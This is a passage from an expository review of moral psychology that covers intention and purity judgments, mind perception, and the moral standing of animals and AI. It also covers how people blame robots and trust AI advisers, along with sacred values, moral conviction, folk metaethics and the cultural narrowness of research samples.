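If intention matters less for purity, people may have a separate mental system for judging impure acts, as some versions of moral foundations theory hold. But Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney objected in 2015 that the impure acts in such studies were odder and less severe than the harmful ones. Oddness could make people think badly of the agent or distract them from what the agent knew. Sweetman and Newman later repeated one of the original experiments with a much larger sample and got the same result (*Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, 2020). However, they used the original stories about incest and poisoning, so Gray and Keeney's objection still applied.

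Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur, in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, found another problem. In one story, your partner freezes the meat of your dead dog and you later eat it by mistake. But your partner froze the meat on purpose, and people may have been condemning that.

Kupfer's group therefore wrote 14 closely matched pairs of stories. In one, a man bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass, and he either notices them or doesn't. These are the average wrongness ratings from both experiments:

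| Study and kind of act | Intentional | Accidental | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, harm (1 to 7) | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Young and Saxe, incest (1 to 7) | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, harm (0 to 6) | 4.58 | 1.73 | 2.85 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, impurity (0 to 6) | 4.14 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

With the matched stories, intention strongly affected judgments of both kinds of act. The effect was still about half a point smaller for impurity, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .079), and Kupfer's group concluded that intention matters equally for both. In a second experiment, intention mattered about as much for bizarre acts such as drinking urine as for everyday disgusting ones.

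In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, Sweetman and McManus suspected that 14 pairs of stories were too few. Stories vary just as people do, so adding participants cannot make up for having too few stories. They calculated that the original design had only about a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). They expanded the set to 70 pairs, analyzed ratings from 226 people, and found that intention mattered slightly less for impure acts (d = 0.27, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41). Adjusting for how odd the acts seemed hardly changed the difference.

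Their estimate was 0.49 points on the rating scale, almost exactly what Kupfer's group had found, and the larger of the two studies gave the more precise estimate. In Young and Saxe's comparison of harm and incest, the corresponding figure was 2.84 points (4.63 − 1.79). Better-matched stories seem to remove most of the effect, but the new stories involve things like weevils and farting in an elevator, so we can't tell from them how much intention matters for incest.

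The small remaining effect is consistent with both separate moral systems and a single one, as Sweetman and McManus accept. A purity system might give intention somewhat less weight than a harm system does, but a single system could produce the same effect if, for example, disgust drew attention away from what the agent knew, or if people expected more care around food and bodily fluids. The results do count against a purity system that ignores intention altogether, because intention made a large difference even for impure acts (d = 1.04). To separate the remaining possibilities, supporters of a purity system would have to specify how it weighs intention and predict a pattern that a single system would not produce.

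## Minds, moral patients and the judgment of machines

People who blame a nurse for giving the wrong drug assume that she has a mind. Mind perception means attributing mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, to someone or something. Psychologists study these attributions whether or not they are correct, because they seem to affect who counts as a moral agent (able to do wrong and be blamed) and who counts as a moral patient (able to be wronged). Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) go further and call mind perception the essence of moral judgment, the idea behind dyadic morality.

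### Experience and agency

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) shaped this field. It reports surveys in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered all 78 pairs but asked only one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen surveys were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. People completed 2,399 surveys.

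The researchers then looked for capacities that ranked the characters in similar ways, and found two groups. One group, which they called experience, includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The other, agency, includes self-control, planning, memory and telling right from wrong. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents rated normal adults highest on both dimensions and the dead woman low on both. They thought the baby had a lot of experience and little agency, and God the reverse. They placed the fetus and the man in a vegetative state in the middle on experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* notes that they rated the robot moderate on agency and low on experience.

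One personal judgment was which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Another was which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The researchers concluded that people connect agency with responsibility and experience with rights.

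These correlations are based on only 13 characters, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. The harm question also measures feelings more than moral judgment. A dog owner might find hurting the dog more painful than hurting a stranger, without thinking it more wrong.

### How many dimensions there are

Suppose people think that an adult is more capable of both joy and memory than a dog, and a dog more than a frog. Ratings of joy and memory will then correlate perfectly across the three, even if nobody thinks the two capacities are related. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, therefore asked each person about 40 capacities, usually for a single being such as a beetle or a robot, and looked at which capacities people granted or denied together.

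Four studies with 1,442 participants found three groups of capacities, called body (hunger, pain), heart (embarrassment, guilt, knowing right from wrong) and mind (memory, sight, making choices). When the researchers used the 2007 method instead, they found experience and agency again. The 2007 method seems to measure how people compare beings, while the newer one seems to measure which capacities people think go together.

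Other researchers have found different structures. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions but drew the boundaries differently, and under some conditions two of the three each split in two, making five. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least 40 entities, including a rock, a chair and the United Nations, and found a single dimension running from no mind to a highly developed one. However, they used only 11 capacities across their four studies. Including rocks and chairs will also tend to make the difference between having a mind and not having one obscure all other differences.

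The disagreement matters for morality because the original experience dimension combines physical states such as hunger with emotions such as embarrassment, so its correlation with reluctance to harm can't show whether people care more about a being's physical pain or its emotional life.

### Intelligence and harmlessness

Moral standing, in this research, is the degree to which people think an entity deserves moral concern. It can depend on perceived intelligence as well as experience. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, told 59 Americans about "trablans", an invented species that scientists discover on another planet and consider eating. When the description said trablans were intelligent, 94 percent voted against hunting them, compared with 61 percent when it said they were not. Intelligence is closer to agency than to experience, so this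 result doesn't fit the view that only experience earns protection, although participants may also have assumed that intelligent animals suffer more.

Moral standing also depends on perceived character. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports four studies in which people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, regardless of how intelligent the animals were or how much they could feel. The disposition itself mattered rather than the ability to act on it, and people were mainly concerned about harm to humans. A theory based only on perceived minds would not predict this, since a vicious animal can suffer as much as a gentle one.

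### Animals raised for food

People tend to show more moral concern for animals that they think have greater mental capacity. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 959 American meat-eaters rated animals from a list of 32. Across the animals, average ratings of mental capacity correlated at 0.83 with how wrong people thought it would be to eat them. Across participants, the correlation was only 0.24, so those who saw the most mind in animals did not necessarily object most to eating them.

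People may care about dogs because they think dogs have rich minds. Or they may already care about dogs, perhaps because they live with them, and see richer minds in them as a result. Similarly, someone who enjoys eating lamb has a motive to believe that lambs don't feel much. Moral concern and perceived mind would be correlated whichever one caused the other, so researchers need experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

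The trablan experiment is evidence that learning about a being's mind can change the moral standing people give it. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* likewise reports that seeing animals as more capable of experience reduces violence against them for human ends.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the opposite direction by repeating a 2012 Australian experiment. Participants saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, one of which was going to another paddock to eat grass while the other was going to be killed for meat. They rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.81 out of 7 and those of the animal to be killed at 4.66. The difference was statistically significant. The researchers report d = 0.30, which they calculated by dividing by the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves, as in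 most of the studies described so far, gives about 0.15. Participants rated the grazing animal first, so the order could explain some of this small difference.

Earlier researchers thought that people deny animals' minds to feel better about eating them. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) found that this motive may not be necessary. They told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Participants who read that local people eat the animal thought it would suffer less if harmed, even when they were told that the locals only collected animals that had fallen out of trees in storms. None of the participants had been to the country, so they had little to feel guilty about. The effect on whether they thought the animal deserved moral treatment was not significant (p = .097).

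People can also accept that an animal has a mind without giving it moral standing. Piazza and Loughnan told British pork-eaters that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either smarter or less smart than dogs. Participants believed what they read about all three. Intelligence raised the moral standing of tapirs and trablans, but not of pigs.

Seeing something get hurt can also make people attribute more mind to it. Bownds (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, describes experiments by Daniel Wegner and his collaborators in which people seemed to assume that if harm had occurred, someone must have felt it. The victims included vegetative patients, corpses and robots. Moral judgments can therefore affect how much mind people perceive, as well as the reverse, and a rating of how much an entity can feel may partly reflect how the rater already thinks people should treat it.

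### Blaming robots and letting them decide

If people see some agency in robots but little experience, they should be willing to blame a robot but unlikely to sympathize with it. In 2015, Malle and colleagues compared judgments of a robot and a human in the same dilemma. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. In two experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and blamed it more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought diverting it was permissible.

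In 2025, Malle and a larger group reported 13 studies with 7,670 people in the United States and Japan, and found that people apply broadly similar norms to humans and robots, although earlier results had suggested that they hold robots to a more utilitarian norm. The difference that held up was that people blamed a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. They may excuse a human who can't go through with it because they understand how hard the decision is, but make no such allowance for a robot. The researchers' evidence for this explanation was mixed.

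In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray examined whether people think machines should make moral decisions at all, which is a separate question from how much to blame a robot for its decision. People did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, even when the decisions turned out well. Those who thought machines less able to think and feel objected more. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise for reducing the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

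People and machines often share control, so blame has to be divided between them. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards manufacturers of faulty cars. The finding is limited to shared control and does not cover cars with nobody at the wheel.

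### Moral advice with and without a label

In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants also trusted both kinds of adviser less when they gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to give more of it than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser.

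This can be consistent with blaming a robot for failing to save the four miners. A person can think a sacrifice was right and still be wary of an adviser who readily recommends one, since that adviser might someday recommend sacrificing them.

Two other studies, however, seem to show trust in machines' moral judgment. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 299 Americans compare university students' explanations of why certain acts were wrong with explanations by the language model GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher.

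The studies differ mainly in what the researchers varied. Myers and Everett presented the same advice as coming from a human or an AI, so their results measure the effect of the label. Aharoni's and Dillion's participants compared different texts without being told who wrote them, so these results measure the quality of the writing and reasoning. Someone can prefer the AI's text and then trust it less after learning that an AI wrote it. The problems differed too. Readers write to The Ethicist about relatives, colleagues and money, and a good answer can acknowledge both sides, whereas an adviser in a sacrificial dilemma has to approve or reject a killing. Rating one piece of advice as trustworthy is also different from being willing to rely on the adviser next time.

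In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI responses to personal troubles as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew which responses were AI-written. But the study measured compassion, and people may be more reluctant to leave moral decisions to AI.

How an AI is presented also affects how people judge its moral capacities. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people thought a warm chatbot was more capable of moral emotions when little was at stake, but thought a competent one was more capable in serious cases, especially when it gave utilitarian advice. According to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describing an AI as more intelligent also leads people to expect more moral behavior from it, though participants still did not expect it to be more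 moral than humans.

### How many people think AI can feel

People give more moral standing to AIs that seem friendly, as they do with animals. In 2024, Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis had 1,163 people judge how wrong it would be to harm various imaginary AIs. A humanlike body and signs of good social intentions, such as cooperating and recognizing emotions, made the most difference.

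Estimates of how many people think current AI can feel depend heavily on the question. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites the 2023 AIMS survey, in which one in five adults in a nationally representative American sample said that some AI systems are already sentient, meaning able to feel, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. These answers predate the systems people use now. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming got a much higher figure, 67 percent, in a study of 300 Americans published in 2024, because they counted everyone who allowed some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. People who used ChatGPT more attributed more experience to it.

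For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 838 Americans to estimate the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These are the median answers:

| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

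The public's median of 5 percent for 2024 is compatible with the AIMS result. If a fifth of people are certain that AI can already feel and most of the others think it very unlikely, the median will still be low.

In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. Support was still far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, even though people were asked to assume that the systems could have experiences.

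## Sacred values, moral conviction and belief in moral objectivity

Two people can both say that animals deserve protection and hold that opinion in very different ways. One might give it up for cheaper food, while the other would not give it up at any price. Psychologists use three concepts to describe how a moral attitude differs from a preference:

- **Sacred value:** a value that its holder refuses to trade against money or other ordinary goods. Some researchers call it a protected value.
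- **Moral conviction:** the degree to which a person sees an attitude of theirs as a matter of right and wrong.
- **Belief in moral objectivity:** the belief that a moral claim is true or false whatever any person or culture thinks of it.

A person can have a sacred value, a moral conviction or a belief in moral objectivity without having the other two. Suppose a company wants to cut down an old forest. One villager would refuse any sum for it because her ancestors are buried there, but she sees this as her family's custom, not as a question of right and wrong. Her neighbor thinks cutting it down would be morally wrong, but he would accept it if the money paid for a hospital, and he believes moral views are just products of upbringing. A third villager is sure that the question of whether it is wrong has a correct answer, but has never much cared what the answer is.

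### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not even compare it with ordinary goods. In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary good for another, such as by paying someone to clean the house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as in selling the right to adopt an orphan. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

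According to Tetlock's theory, even considering a taboo trade-off is an offense. A mother who works out what price she would accept for her child has failed as a parent, even if she then turns the offer down. The researchers therefore predicted that people would condemn someone who thought for a long time about a taboo trade-off but respect someone who did so about a tragic one.

They tested this with 228 people and a story about Robert, who manages health care at a hospital. In the taboo version, he can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 it would cost on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, there is one liver, and he must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. These are the average outrage scores, from 1 to 7:

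| Robert's choice | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: keeps the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Robert provoked more than twice as much outrage when he saved Johnny after long thought as when he did so at once. When he had to choose between two children, people thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. This fits the prediction, but people may have been judging his character. A man who needs time to decide whether a child is worth a million dollars might choose differently next time. The stories also varied the difficulty of the decision together with the time it took, so the results don't show which one mattered.

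A sacred value can also make a decision easier, because someone who refuses to weigh it against anything else has little to work out. Hanselmann and Tanner found in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that the difficulty people saw in a choice and the negative emotions it caused followed different patterns across the three kinds of trade-off.

Communities disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock's team asked members of campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the 12 libertarians were hardly annoyed. Socialists also objected more than the others to routine purchases.

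### Protected values and quantity

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people who refuse to trade off certain values are following rules about actions, such as "do not destroy forests", and are less concerned with results. Someone following this rule may think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, while someone concerned with results should think destroying the large one is worse. Baron and Spranca call the first response quantity insensitivity. In five studies, participants showed more of it for the values they refused to trade. They were also angrier at the thought of trading these values, and more inclined to deny that such trade-offs were ever necessary.

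Quantity insensitivity depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students scenarios such as one about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students named the largest loss they would accept, after reading an example in which two species died out. The more protected values these students had, the smaller the loss they accepted (r = −0.57). The other half answered yes or no to a series of losses, from 2 species to 18. In this group, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (r = 0.38).

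Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether to cause any harm at all, while the second implies that some trade-off is appropriate and draws attention to the total saved. They compare this to selling an heirloom. Respect for the heirloom may make its owner reluctant to sell at any price, but once the owner has decided to sell, the same respect may lead them to insist on the best price.

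Protected values are sometimes associated with a preference for inaction and sometimes with a preference for action. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were especially averse to harmful acts as opposed to harmful omissions. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values tended to prefer action in environmental scenarios. A rule against destroying forests and a duty to save them can both be sacred, and they conflict when saving one forest means cutting down another.

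### Offering money for peace

Most of these participants were students with little at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All of them opposed the compromises in these deals. The researchers classed respondents as absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify accepting them. By this definition, 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists.

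Each participant read one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money:** the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

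Adding money made non-absolutists less opposed, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The absolutists may have taken the money as a bribe, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in some versions the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, and that also backfired.

Symbolic concessions, which were meant to add nothing material to the deal, had the opposite effect. They nearly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater confidence probably doesn't explain the change.

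The researchers could randomly assign the deals but not who held the land sacred, so absolutists may have reacted differently because of some other trait. But Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the same pattern in another study, in which people who regarded Iran's nuclear program as sacred were less favorable to a deal on it when the deal included $40 billion for Iran.

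### Whether people mean it

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) think people who hold sacred values endorse absolute rules without considering exceptions, much as someone might agree that all apples are red. They doubt that most of these people are bluffing, as negotiators often do when they call something non-negotiable to get a better price.

In one experiment, people said whether they would accept certain harms if the benefits were great enough, then tried to think of benefits that would justify the harms they had ruled out. When the researchers challenged only half of a person's answers this way, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent in that half and barely changed in the other.

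In another experiment, participants judged a new kind of wheat that might cause harm, such as making a wild plant extinct. Even when participants had said that such a harm was unacceptable whatever the benefit, they approved of the wheat 43 percent of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million. If the chance of harm was one in 10, they approved 7.5 percent of the time.

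Someone who gave a species infinite value would refuse any risk to it, because even a tiny fraction of infinity is infinite. If a person accepts a one-in-10-million risk of losing a species for a benefit worth $1,000, and she weighs risks consistently, the species is worth at most $10 billion to her (1,000 × 10,000,000), which is large but finite. She may instead be treating such a small risk as zero. But another experiment found that people with protected values were also more accepting when the amount of harm was smaller, which treating small risks as zero cannot explain.

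Baron and Leshner's data suggest that many protected values are held quite firmly, although they conclude that such values are "strong opinions, weakly held". When they challenged 51 protected values in one experiment, participants kept 34. Participants who gave one up had most often thought of a trade within the same value, such as sacrificing one species to save several others. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, and accepting it doesn't show that people would trade the value for money.

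Rewording can also weaken a refusal. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Robert could say, for instance, that the million dollars would buy equipment that saves other children. Saying so may be manipulative, but it may also add a relevant fact that the original story left out.

Bluffing is a weaker explanation for the responses to the peace deals. A person holding out for a better offer should become more willing to accept as the offer improves, but the absolutists became more opposed. They also had nothing to gain by bluffing in a survey about imaginary deals. Some people who call a value absolute have probably just not thought of exceptions, but others refuse more firmly when they are offered more.

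### How moral conviction differs from a strong attitude

Refusing to trade something is different from seeing it as a moral matter. Linda Skitka measures the second by asking people about it. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes typical questions, such as how much people's feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Skitka lets participants decide what is moral, rather than starting from a list of moral concerns as moral foundations theory does.

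*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* illustrates moral conviction with views on legalizing marijuana. One person wants it to be legal because they enjoy it, another because most people around them accept it, and a third because they think a ban is wrong. Only the third has a moral conviction. All three might feel equally strongly, so researchers also measure how important, certain or extreme an attitude is and check whether moral conviction predicts anything beyond what those measures predict.

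Skitka's group reports that it does:

- **Intolerance:** People with stronger moral convictions want more distance from those who disagree, in both the United States and China. In laboratory studies, they even sat farther away from them.
- **Authority:** When the US Supreme Court upheld states' right to allow physician-assisted suicide, people's moral convictions predicted whether they accepted the decision better than their earlier view of the Court did.
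- **Majority opinion:** People with strong moral convictions are less likely to conform to a majority, even when they have to disagree in public.
- **Activism:** Moral conviction goes with voting, protesting and volunteering, about equally on the left and the right.

According to *Moral and religious convictions*, independence from authorities and peers is the most robustly replicated of these effects. People with strong moral convictions can also become indifferent to procedure. In one experiment, participants who were sure that a defendant was guilty thought his death was equally fair whether the state executed him after a trial or a vigilante killed him before the trial.

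Moral conviction is moderately linked with activism. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which moral conviction or a sense of obligation correlated at 0.36 with taking part in protests. By the calculation used earlier for judgment and conduct, if half of a group had strong convictions and half protested, convictions would correctly predict whether someone protested in 68 percent of cases.

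Most of this evidence is correlational, and measurement error can distort it, as it can in the panel studies of moral foundations. If a survey measures the strength of an attitude imprecisely, moral conviction could seem to have an effect of its own even if it had none. This is less of a problem where conviction and attitude strength predict opposite outcomes, as Skitka's group says they sometimes do.

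### How issues become moral and cease to be

Over the past 50 or 60 years, more people have come to see smoking as a moral issue instead of a personal preference. Evidence that smoke harms bystanders may have contributed. The psychologist Paul Rozin proposed that an issue can become moral by "piggybacking" on an existing moral belief. For example, someone who thinks killing is wrong may come to see eating meat as wrong because it involves killing animals.

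In 2019, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues included piggybacking in a "push-pull" model. Strong emotions and recognizing a moral link push people towards seeing an issue as moral. Other forces, such as the pleasure of eating meat or resentment at being lectured, pull them back.

According to Skitka's review, there is better evidence that attitudes become moral through emotion than through perceived harm or piggybacking. *Attitude moralization*, by Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, draws on two experiments and a field study to conclude that attitudes probably don't become moral through intuition or perceived harm. The finding about harm counts against the dyadic theory. The evidence for emotion doesn't strengthen the claims about incidental disgust, because it concerns emotions about the issue itself.

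Researchers know less about how people stop seeing an issue as moral, which Skitka's group calls demoralization. Divorce may be an example, since the share of Americans who tell Gallup that it is morally acceptable has grown considerably since 2001. But the increase could also mean that people still see divorce as a moral issue and have changed sides, for example because they now think it would be wrong to trap someone in a bad marriage.

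If moral foundations determined which issues people see as moral, liberals' and conservatives' convictions should depend on different foundations. Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Values in Context*, using five studies with 3,327 participants and four issues. They found political differences, but these varied by issue and often didn't match the theory. The researchers suggest that moral foundations may better predict which side people take than whether they see their position as moral. They add that some foundations, such as authority, may reflect convention rather than morality.

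### Whether people think morality is objective

Skitka's review also reports that, across 21 issues, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true. Folk metaethics is the study of what ordinary people think moral claims are. Its main question is whether people generally regard morality as objective.

In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked students whether statements about facts, morals, conventions and tastes were true, false or an opinion. The students then learned that someone disagreed with them, and said whether that person was mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. On average, they treated moral statements as almost as objective as facts, and much more objective than conventions or tastes.

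The answers depended heavily on the issue. Students mostly thought there was a fact about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a vacation, but treated abortion and assisted dying as matters of opinion. This finding and Skitka's correlation can both hold, even though many people have strong convictions about abortion, because her correlation compares people judging the same issue, while Goodwin and Darley compared issues. People with strong convictions about abortion may see their view as more objective than other people do, even if everyone sees abortion as less objective than bank robbery. Perceived agreement probably explains part of the difference between issues, since *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reports that believing others agree makes a moral claim seem more objective.

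Whether people treat a moral question as having a single right answer also depends on who disagrees. In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants about acts such as stabbing a passerby to test a new knife. When two people from the participants' own culture disagreed about the act, participants tended to say that at least one of them must be wrong. They were less inclined to say so when one of the two came from an isolated tribe, and less still when one was an extraterrestrial with a completely different psychology. Participants may therefore be relativists who seem like objectivists only when everyone shares their standards. Or they may have assumed that an extraterrestrial means something different by "wrong", in which case the two don't really disagree.

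Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright tried to prevent such misunderstandings in two studies published in 2020. They explained the possible positions and had participants do exercises before answering. Participants then rejected objectivity in most of their answers. They often chose cultural relativism, the view that moral truth depends on culture, or non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Participants often favored different positions on different tasks. Their answers undermine the argument that morality is probably objective because ordinary people experience it that way. However, participants may have formed these views during the exercises.

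### Absolutism, politics and views that may not exist

Political differences over the nature of morality could help explain why some disputes are so bitter. In *Studies reveal the real political divide is over the nature of morality*, Goyal describes survey data from 59 countries in which conservatives tended towards moral absolutism and liberals towards relativism. In experiments, conservatives were more likely to agree that "What is moral or immoral does not change based on the circumstances." Goyal's team also analyzed millions of posts on X and found that conservatives more often used phrases such as "always wrong" and "never okay".

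Absolutism in this sense is different from belief in objectivity. A utilitarian may think that lying is usually wrong but right when it saves a life, and that this is true whatever anyone believes. She would be classed as a relativist on the survey because she agrees that morality depends on the situation, even though she believes in objective moral truth. Relativists on these measures also don't necessarily have weak moral convictions.

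A more basic objection is that most people may have no settled view about objectivity for researchers to measure. The philosopher Michael Gill suggested in 2009 that ordinary moral thought may be indeterminate on the question. In 2020, Lance Bush and David Moss reported that when people explained how they understood the usual questions about disagreement, many had not understood them as researchers intended. Someone who says that two people can both be right may mean that each has a right to an opinion, or that the two are imagining different circumstances, and neither answer shows what the person thinks about moral truth.

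People can disagree about abortion all their lives without asking what makes a moral claim true, just as they can speak grammatically without a theory of grammar. Goodwin and Darley's students and those who did Pölzler and Wright's exercises may therefore have made up their answers about objectivity when a researcher asked, much as people in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never held. In that case, their conflicting answers would not reveal conflicting beliefs about objectivity.

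## Moral judgment and fairness across cultures

Most of what psychologists know about moral judgment comes from people in a few rich countries. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) cited a count in which 96 percent of the samples in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. They also argued that the people in these samples, whom they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), were often unusual, even in how they saw the Müller-Lyer illusion. American students saw its two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion at all.

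Samples have widened very little since then. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, reports that 10 percent of the samples in the journal *Psychological Science* came from non-Western countries in both 2014 and 2017, and 9 percent in the first three months of 2023. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, counted 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68 percent were Western, 10 percent were Asian, and 9 percent came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. The articles didn't name a country for another 13 percent. Psychology papers now come from more places, but according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, this is mostly because researchers in China publish more.

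Adding countries to a study doesn't always add much cultural variety. Awad points out that highly educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Western participants. They are also the easiest people to recruit online.

### Considerations, weights and facts

When people in two places judge the same act differently, they may be attending to different considerations, giving the same considerations different weights, or believing different facts. A simple model keeps these apart:

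severity = (weight of harm × perceived harm) + (weight of intent × perceived intent) + …

The weight a person gives a consideration is a moral judgment, while how much of it they perceive in an act is a factual one. Suppose people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago both give harm a weight of 2, but people in Bhubaneswar rate the harm of a widow eating fish at 3 and people in Chicago rate it at 0. Their verdicts will differ by 6 points (2 × 3) without any moral disagreement. Turiel's group explained Shweder's results this way, whereas Shweder thought people in Bhubaneswar also gave weight to considerations that Americans weighted at zero.

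Ratings can also differ because a questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, as the moral foundations questionnaires did in part.

### Intent in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere excuse accidents. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Himba herders in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Participants heard four stories, about hitting someone, poisoning a well, taking someone's bag and eating a forbidden food. The character acted on purpose in one story and by accident in another. In the other two, the character had either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the character deserved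 punishment, and what others would think of the character.

Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about 5 times as high when someone acted on purpose or with a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The effect of intent varied most between societies for theft and hardly at all for the food taboo, although one might expect cultures to differ most over the food taboo if intent matters less for purity than for harm.

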